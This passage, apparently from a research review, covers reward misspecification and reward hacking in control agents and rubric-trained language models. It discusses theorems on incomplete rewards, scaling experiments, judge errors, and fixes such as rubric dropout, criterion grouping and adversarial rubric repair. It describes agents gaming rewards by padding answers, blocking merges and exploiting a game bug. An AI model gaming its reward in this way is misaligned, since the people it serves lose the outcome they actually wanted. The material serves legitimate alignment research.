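How much true reward an agent loses also depends on how hard it trains. An agent with a larger network, longer training or finer control will exploit mistakes in its reward model that a weaker agent may never find. Good results after a short training run therefore don't show that a simple reward will work with a stronger agent.

### When the reward leaves something out

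The best-known theorem on this question, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), concerns rewards that omit something people value. The paper models the world as a list of attributes. The owner wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward covers only some of the attributes and rises strictly with each one it covers. If the agent keeps improving its score until it settles at the maximum, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a covered one, so its score would not yet be at the maximum.

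Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case with two attributes, which could describe a cleaning robot. The owner cares equally about the amount of floor cleaned, x, and gentleness towards the furniture, y, so the true value is x + y. Neither x nor y can fall below 0, and the robot's resources limit it to states where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The reward depends only on x. The table shows one path the robot might take.

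| Stage | Floor cleaned (x) | Gentleness (y) | Resources used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| After using up spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| After giving up some gentleness | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Maximum score | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

An owner who checked early would see the value improve almost to its maximum of 6.64. Further training leaves the owner worse off than at the start. But if the robot had started at x = 2 and y = 2, where the true value is 4, the same final state would have left the owner slightly better off.

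The loss is limited here because gentleness can't fall below 0. The main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. Its condition is that, for every value u, the states that are possible with the available resources and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds those resources or makes the world worse than u. By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete reward of this kind, any omitted attribute and any u, the attribute's minimum can be set low enough that full optimisation leaves the true value at or below u. In the example, x can never exceed 4.32, however much gentleness the robot gives up. If gentleness could fall to −10, the final value would be about −5.7.

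Neth objects that this condition is too weak to guarantee a loss, because the actual minimum may not be low enough. It is also too strong, because it excludes any true value with a worst possible level, and incomplete rewards can do harm in such cases too. Neth instead proposes that some omitted attribute must start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. If so, an agent that settles at the maximum score leaves the owner worse off. Neth's condition holds for the robot that starts at (3, 3) but not for the one that starts at (2, 2).

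An unreadable neural reward that ignores gentleness would have the same effect. But a reward short enough to read can include fewer attributes, so it will probably omit more.

The theorem doesn't cover reward trees, because their rewards aren't strictly increasing. If the cleaning robot earned 1 point for any x of at least 3.5 and 0 otherwise, it would have no reason to trade away or preserve gentleness after reaching 3.5. The states (3.5, 3) and (3.5, 0) would earn the same reward, although their true values are 6.5 and 3.5.

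### Trading one term for another

A weighted sum can reward bad behaviour even when it includes every relevant term. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per metre travelled and loses 10 per collision. If knocking a chair aside instead of going round it leaves time for another 11 metres, the collision raises the score by 1. With a penalty of 100, a collision would still raise the score whenever it left time for more than 100 extra metres.

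The weighted sum is right if the owner would accept that exchange. But the demonstrations or comparisons used to set the weights may include few such choices, as with the careful driver's weight on collisions.

One alternative is to end the run at the first collision and cancel all the points earned. Distance could then never make up for a collision that has happened, but the agent could still raise its average score by risking collisions to cover more distance. A careful policy that always covers 100 metres would score 100, while a faster one that covers 120 metres but crashes in 10% of runs would average 108.

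Shaping terms reward progress towards a goal, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each one added is something else for the agent to exploit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can make it best for the agent to stay there forever. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, but the craft must then wait 1,000 steps before it can earn anything else. Repeated landings average about 0.1 points per step. If hovering near the pad earns 5 points per step, a twentieth of the landing bonus, hovering forever is about 50 times as rewarding. Potential shaping avoids this problem.

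### Flat leaves and sharp edges

A reward tree gives the same reward to all behaviour in a leaf, so the agent gains nothing by doing better within that leaf. Suppose a tree gives a robot 1 point per step if it is more than 0.6 metres from a person and 0 otherwise, although the person would prefer a metre. The shortest route to the robot's goal passes close to the person. To stay in the higher-reward leaf, a robot that can control its position to within 0.3 metres has to aim for a distance of about 0.9 metres, while one accurate to 0.05 metres can aim for 0.65. The more precise robot gets the same reward per step and reaches its goal sooner, but the person likes its behaviour less.

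A small error in a threshold matters more when the reward jumps at that threshold. The best FoodLava tree, for example, put one edge of the food at 7.95 instead of 8, so an agent with precise control could stop at 7.97, earn the maximum on every step and never reach the food. The "loose" trees described earlier had the same weakness over a wider area. A reward that rose smoothly towards the food would give the agent a reason to keep going. The soft version of a differentiable tree would rise this way near the threshold, but it is harder to read.

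### Stronger agents on hand-written rewards

The classic control experiments on this are in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested nine flawed rewards on four simulated tasks: directing automated cars, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The largest networks trained were 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest. On five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. For example, when the reward was average speed, cars controlled by small networks let others merge from a highway on-ramp, but cars controlled by larger networks blocked the ramp.

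| Fault in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantities | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

Nine rewards are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest checking what a reward measures before checking its weights. Wrong weights can still do harm. With one wrongly weighted Riverraid reward, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it did fall with longer training.

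Most of the flawed rewards correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even in runs by trained agents. A designer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning of the flaws.

All nine rewards used a few named quantities, so this kind of readability did not prevent reward hacking. But Pan and colleagues deliberately added the flaws, so the experiments don't show whether a reader would have found them. The experiments also didn't include reward trees.

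No control study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a comparable test on rewards written by language models, training agents of increasing strength on a fixed reward while tracking the true reward. Eureka chooses its final reward by the agents' true success, which removes faults those agents exploit but not faults only a stronger agent would find. *RHyVE* (2026) proposes taking the agent's competence into account when verifying rewards written by language models.

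### Checklists written in plain language

The best recent measurements come from language models trained on rubrics. A rubric is a weighted checklist with criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is usually the share of the total weight that the answer earns, so it is a sum of labelled components.

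A bad answer can score well because the judge wrongly credits it with meeting some criteria, or because the rubric has no criterion that covers its flaws. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and used a panel of three leading models to check the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

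| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

In about a third of the mistakes, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

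Using a stronger judge did not make up for the criteria missing from the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model given medical training with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, while 8.6% rewarded correctness or leaving out unwanted content. Anyone could have calculated this imbalance before training. The imbalance is consistent with how the answers changed, but the evidence is correlational.

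*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria is a large part of the problem. It compares coverage, a score on the kind of detailed rubric used in training, with appropriateness, a score on separate criteria written by physicians. A language model assigned both scores. The table shows results for a small medical model.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
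|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with a shorter limit on answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten to include a condition that voids the credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

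When the reward is a sum, a model can make up for a missed decision by adding easy material. The researchers detected this before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Making both changes would raise the reward by about 6 points if the effects are additive.

Grouping the criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This supports the argument about sums, but missing criteria could account for much of the remaining loss. Training on a sum also lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue, but raised it in writing.

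### Which of these faults apply to control

Misjudged criteria are mostly a problem for judges of language. When a simulator reports a car's speed, nobody has to infer it from a sentence. But the problem also arises when a neural network supplies the feature, as with VisionReward's yes/no questions or a feature taught by hand, and it can arise when a sensor or simulator is faulty. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of a level while the game continued, so they collected reward for surviving without shooting. Reading the reward could not have revealed the bug, because it was in the game.

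The problem of missing criteria applies fully to control. Even if every feature in a robot's reward is perfectly accurate, the robot can still damage something that none of them measures, so detecting missing features matters. A robot can also trade one term off against another, since most hand-written control rewards are sums. The finding with the strong judge is therefore more relevant to robots than the large rise under the weak one.

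### Omitting criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop a trick for satisfying one criterion from earning a reward every time.

Late in training, the largest model's score from a stronger judge was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science with the larger omission rate than without omission. Omission slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without omission. Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, as was giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers.

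Omitting related criteria together worked even better. If three criteria are nearly the same and each has an independent 50% chance of omission, all three are omitted in only one step out of eight, compared with half the steps if they are omitted as a group. A control engineer could similarly group correlated features, such as different measures of distance to the same object.

Random omission would not fix the robot's collisions, however. If the program omits each term half the time, a collision that gains 11 metres still raises the score by 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 points on average. Yang and colleagues show more generally that, before the training algorithm rescales the scores, omission shrinks the average advantage of every answer by the same factor. Any benefit therefore has to come from the added noise, which for a robot would include training steps with no penalty for collisions.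 Omission also cannot add a missing feature.

### Grouping criteria

Grouping is better suited to the collision problem because it changes which behaviour scores highest. In a group of three criteria, satisfying one earns credit only if the other two also hold. If each of those holds 20% of the time, independently of the other, satisfying the first earns 4% of the group's weight on average. If each holds 90% of the time, it earns 81%. The model therefore gains little from satisfying the easy criteria in a group when it usually fails the others.

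The drawback is weaker feedback. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that the algorithm compared contained only answers with the same reward, so it could learn nothing from those sets. A robot that always collides early would have the same difficulty if any collision cancelled its whole score. A designer could use small penalties early in training and the strict rule later, although the agent might learn some bad trade-offs in the meantime.

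The best grouped version still left appropriateness at 36.8, far below the untrained model's 54.1. It adds the group scores together, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying others. For a robot, it would make sense to put safety conditions in the same group as the task they protect.

### Repairing the reward before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for exploits in advance. One language model tries to write an answer that has a serious defect but still earns full marks under the rubric. If it succeeds and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

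The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones. Models trained on repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. Since padding is a common form of reward hacking, the controlled results suggest that the repairs helped reduce hacking, but the study did not measure it directly.

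Writing an actual bad answer was important, because accuracy rose to only 71.7% when a model just described possible defects. Checking a reward by reading it and imagining what might go wrong may therefore be much less effective than producing an example.

For control, the equivalent would be to search a simulator for trajectories that score highly but look wrong. A readable reward would help direct the search, since the conditions on a tree's highest-reward leaf show which states to try, and the weights in a sum show how many metres would outweigh a collision. A person could then correct the threshold or weight and search again. This approach seems promising, but it depends on a search strong enough to find what the agent would find. Nobody appears to have tested it on reward trees.

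### Revising the reward as the agent learns

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the reward during training can prevent the losses in their theorem. When the cleaning robot reaches x = 4 and y = 2, a small amount of resources adds four times as much gentleness as floor cleaned, so the owner should switch to rewarding gentleness. They prove that if returns diminish in a suitable way, repeatedly choosing the attributes that give the most and least value for resources, while holding the others constant, leads to the best possible state.

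Neth replies that this requires the owner to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. Someone who could do that would have little need for an incomplete reward. Neth suggests instead stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then writing a better reward. This only requires the owner to know whether the true value is rising or falling.

Holding the omitted attributes constant would help even without a new reward. Starting from (3, 3), the cleaning robot would then reach a true value of 6.58, close to the maximum. But attributes that nobody measures are hard to hold constant. A common substitute is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, such a penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to nearly stop the model from learning.

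Revisions also have to come early enough. When the medical training on the summed rubric was repeated, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. The most encouraging evidence for control is that longer questioning fixed Bewley and Lecue's loose trees, although people who hadn't designed the method might be slower to notice a problem.

### Easier to exploit or easier to correct?

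An agent learns from a reward's scores, not its formula, so making the formula readable doesn't in itself help the agent exploit it. Simplicity is the more plausible danger, because a simple reward may omit more of what matters, give the same score across large regions of states, or fix one trade-off between goals for every situation. Neural rewards can avoid some of these faults, but they can be badly wrong in states far from their training data, as the spoon-feeding robot's reward was.

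Readability probably makes some faults easier to find than others. Someone inspecting a readable reward can see an exchange rate, a misplaced threshold or a rubric that is 90% about including things, but can easily overlook a missing attribute. Testing a reward on edited examples doesn't require readability, because the same edits work on a neural reward. Readability has a clearer advantage for fixing faults. A person can change a threshold directly, whereas correcting a network usually means collecting more data and retraining, which may not have the intended effect.

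A fair test would fit a readable reward and a neural one to the same comparisons, train increasingly strong agents on each, and track the true reward. No published study appears to have done this in full. In the closest result for rubrics, the same criteria led to an appropriateness score of 26.0 when summed and 36.7 when the judge gave a single overall score, which is harder to trace. This counts against itemised sums, but it doesn't compare a readable reward with a neural reward model fitted to preferences, because the overall score also came from a judge following a written checklist.

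The closest result for control comes from Bewley and colleagues' extra experiment on the Follow task, where the variance tree seemed to go from best to worst as training got longer. We would expect this if simple rewards stop being useful sooner, but the experiment covers only one task and uses an older way of growing trees. Kalra and Brown's comparisons didn't vary the agent's strength, although their trees showed warning signs before training that the neural rewards didn't.
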